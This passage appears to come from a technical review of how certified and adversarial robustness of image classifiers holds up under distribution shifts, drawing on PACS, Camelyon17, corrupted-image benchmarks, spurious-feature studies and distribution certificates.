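Certified robustness can largely survive a change in the test data. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, certified smoothed classifiers on an image style absent from the training data, and ACR fell by only about 6%. After the correlation reversal in Colored MNIST, the most stable baseline was wrong on nearly nine images in ten. The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift could explain the difference. But an unseen hospital, new camera locations and simulated fog all reduce certified robustness more than a new style does, even though none of them is designed to reverse a correlation.

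### A fourth style of picture

PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Alhamoud and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three of the styles and certified it on the fourth. They repeated this with each style held out in turn and averaged the results. They also certified the model on the three training styles, which provides a measurement before the shift that the Colored MNIST experiments lack.

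To find out why certification still works on an unseen style, they measured accuracy on noisy images for networks trained with and without noise.

| Noise σ | Trained without noise, training styles | Trained without noise, unseen style | Trained with noise, training styles | Trained with noise, unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 75.1% | 93.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.25 | 60.3% | 52.7% | 91.4% | 75.1% |
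| 0.5 | 23.6% | 21.2% | 86.4% | 68.7% |

At σ = 0.5, training with noise raises accuracy on the unseen style from 21% to 69%. The tolerance to noise that smoothing certificates depend on therefore carries over from one style to another.

The table also roughly separates lost correctness from lost stability. For networks trained with noise, the gap between the training styles and the unseen one is already 14 points at σ = 0.1, where the noise does little harm, and grows to 18 points at σ = 0.5. Most of the loss on PACS thus comes from pictures that the network misclassifies even with little noise.

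### What the 6% measures

These accuracies are hard to reconcile with a drop of only 6% in ACR, because accuracy on noisy images at σ = 0.25 falls by 18% in relative terms.

The definition of ACR may be the reason. Alhamoud and colleagues report the average certified radius "of correctly classified samples" but cite Zhai and colleagues, who average over the whole test set and count errors as zero. If Alhamoud and colleagues averaged over correct answers only, their ACR would not reflect lost accuracy. By the usual definition, a 6% shorter mean radius and the 18% loss of accuracy would together lower ACR by about 23%.

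If errors were counted as zero, the mean radius of the correct answers must have risen by about 14%. That could happen if most of the newly misclassified images had small radii before. Sun, Mao and colleagues showed that easy images dominate the average certified radius (ACR), so losing hard ones barely lowers it. The paper's code page doesn't specify how errors were counted, since it only refers readers to another repository for certification.

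The published curves show the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, so different parts of one curve can come from different models. An ACR computed from such a curve may not describe any single classifier.

The 23% loss on PACS is still far smaller than the roughly eightfold drop estimated for the Consistency model on Colored MNIST. But "only 6%" probably understates how much a new style reduces correct, certified answers.

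### Certificates for rotations and other deformations

Alhamoud and colleagues also certified the classifiers against geometric changes. Rotating a picture by ten degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so the rotated picture usually lies far outside the ℓ2 ball that ordinary smoothing certifies. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding noise to pixel positions instead of brightness.

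For rotations, the procedure draws random angles, turns the image by each of them and averages the classifier's answers. If the angles are uniform between −λ and λ, the answer stays the same for every rotation of up to

R = λ(pA − pB).

With λ = 30 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 24 degrees. Rotation and scaling each need one random number, translation needs two, and a general affine deformation, which can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, needs six. Another version uses smooth, wave-like distortions built from a discrete cosine transform (DCT). On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 21.8% for an earlier method.

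On PACS, much of this robustness carried over to the unseen style, though less did for strong deformations. With the weakest random rotations Alhamoud and colleagues tried, accuracy was 94.0% on the training styles and 79.0% on the unseen one. With the strongest, it fell to 89.3% and 62.1%.

The more powerful network, a ViT-Base transformer, had a higher ACR on the unseen style than the ResNet-50 for pixel noise and every deformation. A better network therefore starts from a higher ACR, but it does not necessarily lose a smaller share of it when the style changes.

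None of the deformations changes a color or turns a photograph into a sketch. Like the pixel certificates, these certificates cover further changes to each picture already in the new style, but not the change of style itself.

### Visual similarity is a poor guide

Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether robustness survives best in styles that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and with R-FID, a variant designed to be more robust.

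Neither distance predicted the loss of ACR. Photographs were farthest from the other three styles by both measures, yet they kept the most certified accuracy. For translations, ACR was 0.1 higher on photographs than on the training styles.

The networks' earlier training may explain this. In their adversarial training experiments, Alhamoud and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. If the smoothed models started the same way, photographs were absent only from the last stage of their training. FID between the PACS styles can't account for what the network learned before it was trained on PACS.

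Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, found a similarly loose relation between distance and ordinary accuracy. They measured distance in the trained model's features and tested on PACS styles and corrupted versions of them. Accuracy generally fell as distance grew, but for one training method it ranged from 75% to 90% among domains at the same distance. Distance can therefore suggest a trend, but a developer can't rely on it to predict accuracy on the next domain.

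### An unseen hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether the center of each image contains a tumor. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on four hospitals and certified on the fifth. Certified accuracy under pixel noise dropped four times as much as on PACS, or about 24% if they used the same measure for both.

A hospital that tested only ordinary accuracy could miss this problem. A network with standard training classified 94.05% of the fifth hospital's images correctly, compared with 84% of images in the unseen PACS style. The smoothed models are different networks, so the figures can't be combined directly, but they suggest that much of the loss of certified robustness at the new hospital came from reduced margins.

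Adversarial training raised accuracy at the new hospital slightly, to 95.28%, and accuracy under attack from 82.03% to 92.67%. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the differences between hospitals resemble the small pixel changes used in adversarial training. On three of the four other data sets they tried, adversarial training lowered accuracy in the new domain by at least 3.6 points.

### Camera traps at new locations

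The worst result in the paper is on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at several locations. After adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was about 46% at the training locations and about 4% at a new one, measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These are empirical results, not certified ones.

The table shows the results on four data sets under a single attack, projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for the most damaging change. In both tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its full range. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections. The last two columns give robust accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy.

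| Data set | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, new domain | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, new domain | Share that resists, training domains | Share that resists, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 90.7% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 45.5% | 75% | 64% |
| OfficeHome | 68.2% | 47.8% | 43.1% | 26.5% | 63% | 55% |
| VLCS | 77.1% | 66.5% | 50.1% | 36.2% | 65% | 54% |
| TerraIncognita | 66.3% | 26.2% | 51.8% | 5.8% | 78% | 22% |

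On the first three data sets, the model gets fewer answers right in the new domain, and those it still gets right are moderately easier to attack. Both effects are severe on TerraIncognita, where the model loses three fifths of its correct answers and only about a fifth of those that remain withstand the attack.

Although the test is empirical, each successful attack is a real counterexample. A valid certificate for this model could therefore guarantee the right label under changes of that size for at most about 4% of the new location's images.

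The exact size of the collapse is uncertain. Alhamoud and colleagues report that robust accuracy on TerraIncognita fell by only around 35 points in another set of experiments, which allowed changes of up to 8/255. A stronger attack should do more damage, so the two sets of experiments probably differ in some other way too.

### Fog, contrast and noise

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022), in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, kept the image style the same but corrupted the images. They used standard test sets with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Their average certified radius (ACR) explicitly counts errors as zero.

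They sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. Fine grain is high-frequency because it changes from pixel to pixel, while fog is low-frequency because it varies slowly across the picture. The table gives the ACR of plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. It includes individual scores from the paper's appendix for three low-frequency corruptions.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 ACR | Change | ImageNet ACR | Change |
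|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | – | 0.600 | – |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | −21% | 0.256 | −57% |
| High-frequency | 0.435 | −6% | 0.385 | −36% |
| Mid-frequency | 0.353 | −23% | 0.228 | −62% |
| Low-frequency | 0.301 | −35% | 0.155 | −74% |
| Brightness | 0.439 | −5% | 0.419 | −30% |
| Fog | 0.187 | −59% | 0.013 | −98% |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | −70% | 0.027 | −96% |

On CIFAR-10, MACER and SmoothAdv had a higher ACR on clean images than plain Gaussian training, but for all three methods ACR fell to about 79% of its clean value on the corrupted images.

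Sun, Mehra and colleagues then added a single-frequency wave pattern to each image and repeated the test for every frequency. ACR was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and much higher for high ones. The patterns had an ℓ2 norm of 4, far beyond the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25, so these failures don't contradict any certificate.

They trace the weakness to the noise used in training. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies and very little at high ones, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. Relative to the image, the noise therefore mainly disturbs fine detail, and a network trained on noisy images learns not to rely on that detail. In the two-feature model, noise similarly hides the smaller feature first and leaves the classifier dependent on the larger one.

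Two of the paper's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. First, the appendix also tests CROWN-IBP, which certifies networks by computing bounds on their outputs, without smoothing. At radius 0.25, it lost 36% of its certified accuracy on low-frequency corruptions and 5% on high-frequency ones. A smoothed network of the same size lost 34% and 5%, so a method that doesn't rely on Gaussian noise has practically the same weakness. Second, changing the brightness hardly matters on CIFAR-10, although it is also a low-frequency change.

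Unlike brightness changes, fog and low contrast make images more alike. Halving the contrast halves every difference between an image and its average color. A classifier could undo this only by doubling those differences, which would also double the added noise. Smoothing a half-contrast image at σ = 0.25 is therefore as hard as smoothing the original at σ = 0.5, and it gives half the radius.

This allows a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss. In Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, plain Gaussian training had an ACR of 0.416 at σ = 0.25, 0.491 at σ = 0.5 and 0.458 at σ = 1. A network of the same quality that had fully adapted to half contrast would have an ACR of 0.491/2, or about 0.245, which is 59% of the ACR at full contrast. At a quarter of the contrast, it would have 0.458/4, or about 0.115, which is 28%. The network that Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested kept 30% of its ACR on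 low-contrast images without any adaptation.

They argue that the corruptions are not too difficult, because the best empirically robust models stay accurate on all of them. But they chose those models for their high scores on this same benchmark, and staying accurate is easier than keeping a large certified radius when a corruption moves all images closer together. The loss under fog and low contrast is partly real brittleness and partly unavoidable for any classifier.

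### FourierMix

Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose FourierMix, a data augmentation method that perturbs each frequency in proportion to its power in the image.

1. Split the training image into its frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Multiply the strength of each frequency by a random factor close to 1, and shift its phase by a random amount.
3. Transform the result back into an image and blend it with a rotated, shifted or otherwise deformed copy.
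4. Repeat this several times and blend the results with the original image.

A consistency penalty then discourages the network from giving different predictions for noisy copies of the same image or for its FourierMix versions.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the full method raised ACR from 0.363 to 0.460. Adding a simpler consistency penalty to plain Gaussian training gave 0.439, so most of the gain came from consistency. On ImageNet, the simpler penalty raised ACR from 0.256 to 0.395, and the best version with FourierMix reached 0.399. On ImageNet images with fog, ACR rose from 0.013 to 0.041 at best, which is still close to zero.

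The simpler penalty is essentially the Consistency method, whose Colored MNIST classifier followed color almost perfectly. On corrupted photographs, the same method gives one of the largest improvements. Stabilizing a network's predictions helps when the evidence it uses still points to the right label, but does not correct misleading evidence.

### Larger and newer tests

*OODRobustBench* (2024) used attacks, rather than certificates, to measure the adversarial robustness of 706 models under 23 shifts in the data. It reports that robustness fell severely under these shifts, but had a strong positive linear relation with robustness on the training distribution. From this trend, it predicts that existing methods are unlikely to become highly robust on shifted data.

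The linear relation fits the results for ViT-Base on PACS and for MACER and SmoothAdv on corrupted CIFAR-10, where models that did better before the shift also did better after it. It should not hold when a correlation reverses, because in the two-feature model the classifier with the highest ACR before the reversal had the lowest afterward. A developer can rely on the linear relation only if the new data do not reverse a correlation that the model uses.

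*CNS-Bench* (2025), which measures accuracy without attacks, increases the strength of each shift in small steps and records when a classifier first fails. Failures accumulate gradually as snow gets heavier, but most failures for cartoon style occur around one strength. Some models also change rank as the shift grows. An average over severities, like the ACR figures for corrupted images, can hide such a threshold.

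Certification can itself introduce a shift, because many recent smoothing systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, even when the test data come from the training distribution. Training the classifier on especially harmful errors of this kind improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The diffusion model may well make larger errors on an unfamiliar style, but these experiments don't test that.

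### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

The two-feature model shows why a new style can do less damage than a reversed correlation. The classifier trained with noise of σ = 1 gives the spurious feature about 0.6 times the weight of the core feature. If the spurious signal disappears at test time and leaves only noise, the mean margin is

w1/‖w‖ = 1/√(1 + 0.6²), or about 0.86.

When the signal is missing, the certified radii are shorter, but the classifier is still right on 99.8% of examples and certifies 88% of them at radius 0.5. If the signal reverses, the mean margin is about −0.70, and the same classifier is right on only 1% of examples.

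In the PACS training data, style is only weakly correlated with the label because every style contains all seven kinds of object, so a new style has no strong correlation to reverse. The shape of a horse still indicates a horse in a sketch, provided the network recognizes it. This condition matters because most of the loss on PACS came from wrong answers, whereas the two-feature model assumes that the classifier always detects the core feature equally well.

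The closest comparison is the DomainNet experiment by Qiao and colleagues, which used familiar drawing styles but reversed their link to the label. The four baselines were right on only 26% to 33% of the test images, below the 50% expected from guessing. On PACS, the networks trained with noise were right on 69% to 80% of noisy images in an unseen style, well above the 14% or so expected from guessing among seven classes.

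Accuracy below chance is a better sign of a reversed correlation than the size of the loss. Fog reduced ACR on ImageNet by 98% without reversing any correlation. A classifier with no useful evidence can only guess, so one that does consistently worse than chance on balanced classes must be using evidence that favors the wrong classes. TerraIncognita is not a clear case by this test, because ordinary accuracy at the new location is 26%, above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The new location also changes the background and perhaps the mix of species, and each of these changes may contribute to the loss.

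The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because the experiments differ in their images, networks, numbers of classes and training methods, and some of the PACS networks were pretrained on ImageNet. A direct test would certify one classifier under both shifts. DomainNet would work well for this because it has six styles, and Qiao and colleagues used only two. Their smoothed classifiers could be certified both on clip art and sketches with the link between style and class reversed, and on paintings or photographs of the same animals and vehicles.

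## Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

A classifier may rely on a background because the background predicts the training labels. Training for robustness can add a second reason, because a background covers many pixels and is therefore hard for an attacker to change with a small perturbation. Tests on ImageNet models support this for adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, while the results for ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value, are mixed. The ℓ2 results contradict an older expectation that adversarial vulnerability and reliance on backgrounds share a cause and would shrink together.

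### The older view

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. The paper calls a feature useful if its value agrees with the label on average, and robust if the two still agree on average after an attacker has changed every input to weaken that agreement. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust.

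To show that networks learn such features, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new class and perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then trained a fresh network on the perturbed images with the new labels, nearly all of which look wrong to a person. On ordinary test images with correct labels, this network scored 63.3% when the new classes were random and 43.7% when all images from the same original class got the same new class. Random guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In the second version, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from patterns that people can't see.

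Several papers attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it originates in a network's focus on correlations between the label and "style", meaning everything about an image except its content. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) names backgrounds, colors and camera angles as possible sources. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) predicts that adversarial examples would be harder to find if a predictor approximated the true causal mechanism.

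The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't show that non-robust features are spurious, because those features kept predicting the right labels on ordinary test images. A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it, and spurious if its relation to the label can change. A faint texture in an animal's fur might be non-robust and core, while a meadow is robust and spurious. Adversarial training discourages a model from using the texture, but not from using the meadow.

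Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have causes besides non-robust features.

### How an attacker's budget changes a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, start with linear regression. The inputs X are jointly Gaussian, and the output is

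Y = θ\*·X + W,

where W is independent Gaussian noise. The true weights θ\* are nonzero only for the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once those are known, so without an attacker the best model ignores them.

Now an attacker may add a perturbation δ of size at most ε. Its size can be the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the ordinary distance (ℓ2) or the largest single change (ℓ∞). If the model has weights θ, the perturbation can move its prediction by at most ε‖θ‖q. Here ‖θ‖q is the dual norm, which for an ℓp attack satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker chooses the direction that increases the error, so the squared error on one example becomes

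(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖q)².

The unattacked error Y − θ·X is Gaussian with mean zero. If its standard deviation is σθ, its average absolute value is c₁σθ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Averaging over all examples gives the adversarial loss in closed form:

loss = σθ² + 2c₁εσθ‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q².

The first term is the ordinary squared error, which is smallest at θ\*. The other two penalize large weights, so putting some weight on a spurious feature can lower the total loss if it makes the dual norm smaller.

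As an extreme case, suppose there is one core feature with true weight 1, and the spurious feature is a copy of it, possibly multiplied by 3. Every split of the weight between the two features that gives the same total effect then predicts equally well, so only the dual norm of the weights distinguishes the splits.

| Attack | Dual norm | Core feature only | Best split, equal scale | Best split, spurious feature 3 times as large |
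|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | Root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget among the features, so the attack is weaker when the model uses a second feature. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so a second feature of the same scale offers no protection. A larger feature does offer protection, because the same change is small relative to its size. In the last column, the best weighting against an ℓ∞ attack puts all the weight on the spurious feature.

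If the correlation is imperfect, relying on the spurious feature also increases the ordinary error, and the best weights balance the two effects. Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attacker's budget. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only after they enlarged the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlation, performance consistently fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

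The theorem assumes unlimited data and that each input feature is either core or spurious. The second assumption fits a background better than a color, because a color occupies the same pixels as the object.

### Twenty models on five benchmarks

To test the prediction on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with 20 versions adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each architecture had one version for each of five ℓ2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

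| Benchmark | What it measures | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Accuracy on household objects in unusual settings and positions, relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to noise on core regions relative to noise elsewhere | Lower | No consistent change |
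| ImageNet-9 | Loss of accuracy when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class | Larger in 9 of 10 models | Larger in 5 of 10 models |
| Waterbirds | Loss of accuracy when land birds appear on water and water birds on land | Larger in 10 of 10 models | Larger in 6 of 10 models |

On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the version trained with the largest ℓ2 budget.

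Lower accuracy can't fully explain the ℓ2 result. Adversarial training does reduce ordinary accuracy, here from 75.8% to 56.1% on ImageNet, and a weaker model might rely more on backgrounds for that reason alone. But at each of the five levels, the ℓ∞ models are about as accurate on ImageNet as the ℓ2 models, and their reliance on backgrounds increased less consistently.

The ObjectNet comparison is less convincing. Moayeri and colleagues use corrupted ImageNet images as a control, because blur and noise affect object and background alike. Accuracy on those images fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet fell more. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which can make the core features harder to recognize. Adversarial training may also help with noise and so hide part of the loss on the control images.

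For Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer, on a training set in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. The result therefore concerns features learned on ImageNet, and full adversarial training on Waterbirds might behave differently.

The ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 are no better than chance, with five models out of ten showing the effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest, without having measured it, that the scale of the spurious features differs between benchmarks. RIVAL10 has ten classes with quite distinct backgrounds, so an attacker needs a large change to make one background resemble another. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a small change may be enough.

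Tests on six further architectures confirmed the ℓ2 effect overall. With one of these, a wider ResNet-50, some ℓ∞ models relied on backgrounds less than the standard model did. The linear theory can explain why ℓ∞ training would ignore a spurious feature, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain a decrease in reliance.

### When a spurious feature improves robustness

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the older view directly by adding a spurious feature to CIFAR-10. They made most images from five classes slightly redder and most from the other five slightly greener, then trained networks in the standard way. The test images kept the same link between color and class.

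Accuracy rose as the link grew stronger, and it rose up to four times as much under attack as without one. A change in lighting had a similar effect. Accuracy under attack also nearly always rose more than ordinary accuracy when natural backgrounds in the training and test images matched the object's class.

This happens because the color change is much larger than the attack. It raises one color channel by 0.25, or about 64/255, and an attacker limited to 8/255 can undo only an eighth of that. The color therefore remains a dependable clue even when the attack has damaged the finer details.

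This refutes the claim that spurious features in general cause adversarial vulnerability. A narrower claim about faint spurious features could still be true, and Moayeri and colleagues say that the features they studied may differ from those that earlier authors had in mind. Even so, a developer should not take a gain in robust accuracy as a sign that a network has stopped using spurious features.

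### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

Wang and colleagues found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyze because the perturbations change at every step, so they analyzed a two-stage proxy instead.

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Shift each training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
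3. Train a second classifier on the shifted examples, and test it on clean data with balanced groups.

Their data are Gaussian clouds like those of the two-feature model. They describe each feature by its separability, which for a one-dimensional feature is the squared ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. In the two-feature model, separability is about 11 for the core feature and 100 for the spurious one.

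In the calculations, both kinds of perturbation lowered accuracy on the balanced test data when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the core feature has mean 1, and the spurious feature has size 1 but agrees with the label only 70% of the time, so its average signal is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 against the label reduces the core signal from 1 to 0.9 and the spurious signal from 0.4 to 0.3. The spurious feature loses a quarter of its signal and the core feature only a tenth, which favors shifting the second classifier's weight toward the core feature. If the spurious feature instead has size 3 and 90% agreement, as in the two-feature model, its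 signal falls only from 2.4 to 2.3. That is a smaller fraction than the core feature loses, so the perturbation favors the spurious feature.

The worst-case ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it. The most accurate classifier gives the core feature more weight, relative to its average signal, than it gives the spurious feature, so the core feature loses a larger share of its signal. Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations therefore pushes the classifier to rely more on the spurious feature.

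These conditions might explain why ℓ∞ training reduced some networks' reliance on backgrounds, but the separability of a background in photographs is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data with two features, and their calculations use a very small budget of 0.01. The published formula for accuracy within a group can exceed 100%, presumably because of a misprint, so their simulations are better evidence. The simulations agree with the main pattern for both the proxy and ordinary adversarial training.

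### One perturbation for a whole domain

Adversarial training normally computes a separate perturbation for every image. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose computing one for each training domain and adding it to all of that domain's images. They reason that the images in a domain often share a background, such as green grass, while the objects differ, so a shared perturbation should disturb mainly the background.

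They also derive a link between domain-wise adversarial training and the invariance penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues. For small perturbations, ordinary adversarial training penalizes the average length of the loss gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each image's pixels. The domain-wise version first averages the gradients over the domain, then penalizes the length of the average. The invariance penalty is the square of a similar average in which each gradient is weighted by its image.

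That weighting matters a lot for a simple Colored MNIST detector that subtracts the green total from the red total. Adding a little red to every image makes the detector more confident on red digits and less confident on green ones. If colors and labels are balanced, the effects on the average loss cancel, so the domain-wise penalty is roughly zero. The invariance penalty does not vanish, because it depends on how strongly color predicts the label in each domain.

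The experiments on Colored MNIST reflect this weakness. Averaged over the three choices of test domain, ordinary adversarial training scored 57.9%, no better than standard training, and domain-wise training scored 68.4%, slightly less than the invariance penalty. These scores come from settings chosen with data from the test domain.

| Training method | Reversed domain, settings chosen on test data | Reversed domain, settings chosen on training domains |
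|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| One perturbation for all domains | 29.0% | 10.0% |
| One perturbation per domain | 47.5% | 10.2% |

Without access to the test domain, domain-wise training relies on color as much as standard training does. Even with that access, its accuracy stays below the 50% expected from guessing.

The gains on photographs are small. On NICO, which shows objects in varying contexts, domain-wise training scored 72.6% and standard training 72.1%, with error margins of more than 1.5 points each. When Xin and colleagues trained on images with matching backgrounds and tested on random ones, the same two methods scored 72.6% and 71.9%. Ordinary adversarial training scored 70.5% on NICO, so it didn't protect against a changed context either.

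### Answers that stay constant when they should change

Robust training can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study small perturbations that change the true label but not the classifier's answer. They call the perturbed inputs invariance adversarial examples. A certificate can't rule them out, because it guarantees that the answer stays the same.

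They tested a published MNIST model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. To create altered digits automatically, they searched for the training image of another class that was most similar to each digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved each pixel of the digit toward that image by up to 0.4. One author also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people labeled samples of the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

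At least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified model matched the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic examples but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples.

The proof was correct, but the distance limit of 0.4 was too large. Within that distance a 3 can become a 5, and a classifier that gives the same label throughout the ball must get one of them wrong. The 87% figure is based on the original label being correct everywhere in the ball, so it overstates accuracy by human judgment.

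Robust models also did worse than an undefended network. On the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while one defended model, Binary-ABS, agreed 8% of the time. Networks trained against larger perturbations were more vulnerable, and the effect began at perturbation budgets below 0.1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had reported the same pattern on MNIST.

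Tramèr and colleagues explain this reliance with a model in which the true label is the sign of a feature with values −½ and ½. A second feature has values −1 and 1, and in a carefully cleaned data set its sign nearly always matches the first. An ℓ∞ perturbation slightly larger than ½ can reverse the true label, but a classifier that uses only the second feature is robust to perturbations of up to 0.99. Training for robustness beyond ½ therefore favors the wrong feature. As a real example, they suggest the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST but is of little use for handwritten digits in general.

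Moayeri and colleagues found the same preference for large spurious features under ℓ∞ attacks. In the model, randomly varying the second feature during training would remove this preference. Tramèr and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts brought robust models closer to human judgment on MNIST, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

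The smoothing certificates for Colored MNIST probably don't cover changes of this kind. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 gives an ℓ2 distance of 11.2, and changing 25 pixels by 1 gives 5. The largest radius CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25 is 0.953. Excessive invariance would become a concern if better methods certified much larger radii.

### From adversarial training to smoothing

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 models, none of them a smoothed classifier, but their linear theory applies to smoothing almost directly. Training noise acts as a ridge penalty, so the loss with noise increases with σθ and ‖θ‖, as the loss under an ℓ2 attack does. Setting the derivative of the ℓ2 loss to zero shows that the weights that minimize it, unless all zero, also minimize the loss with some amount of training noise. In this linear setting, switching from ℓ2 adversarial training to training with noise therefore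 gives models from the same family, with the same tendency to use spurious features.

Image networks are not linear, but noise may make them rely more on backgrounds for another reason. Gaussian noise mainly hides fine detail, as the experiments on corrupted images showed. Xin and colleagues note that a background like grass is mostly coarse patterns, while an object's shape and texture contain more detail. If so, noise hides more of the object than of the background.

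Some authors instead expect smoothing to help. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) treats spurious correlations in text classifiers as weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, derives a training objective to counter them, and argues that this objective aligns with randomized smoothing. However, it assumes that the attacker can manipulate the spurious features, which is not the case in the setting where backgrounds cause trouble.

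The closest test on images is SmoothAdv, which combines adversarial training with smoothing. If adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features, SmoothAdv should do worse than plain Gaussian training after a correlation reverses. In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, it was less accurate at both noise levels on CelebA but more accurate at both on Colored MNIST. The CelebA differences are only three and six points, which is within the uncertainty if the scores come from about 100 images. On Colored MNIST, color was already the better predictor during training, so adversarial examples could add little to a network's reliance on it. ImageNet-9 would be more informative because it changes only the backgrounds of the objects. The standard ResNet-50 also lost less than a tenth of its accuracy there, so there is plenty of room for smoothing to increase the loss.

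## Guarantees on accuracy over shifted distributions

A smoothed classifier can keep its large certified radii after a correlation reverses and still be wrong on most images. Distribution certificates bound a classifier's error over every test distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. On Colored MNIST, one such bound is exact for a classifier that follows color, but it is a 90% error rate. Making the classifier insensitive to color, or giving a separate guarantee for each group, provides more useful guarantees.

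### A bound from two numbers

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error of any classifier using only its error on the training distribution and the distance between the training and test distributions. The method doesn't require knowledge of the network's internals, so it scales to large ImageNet models.

They use the Hellinger distance H. Let p and q be the probabilities of an example, meaning an input together with its label, in the two distributions. Then

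H² = 1 − Σ √(p·q),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no example can occur in both.

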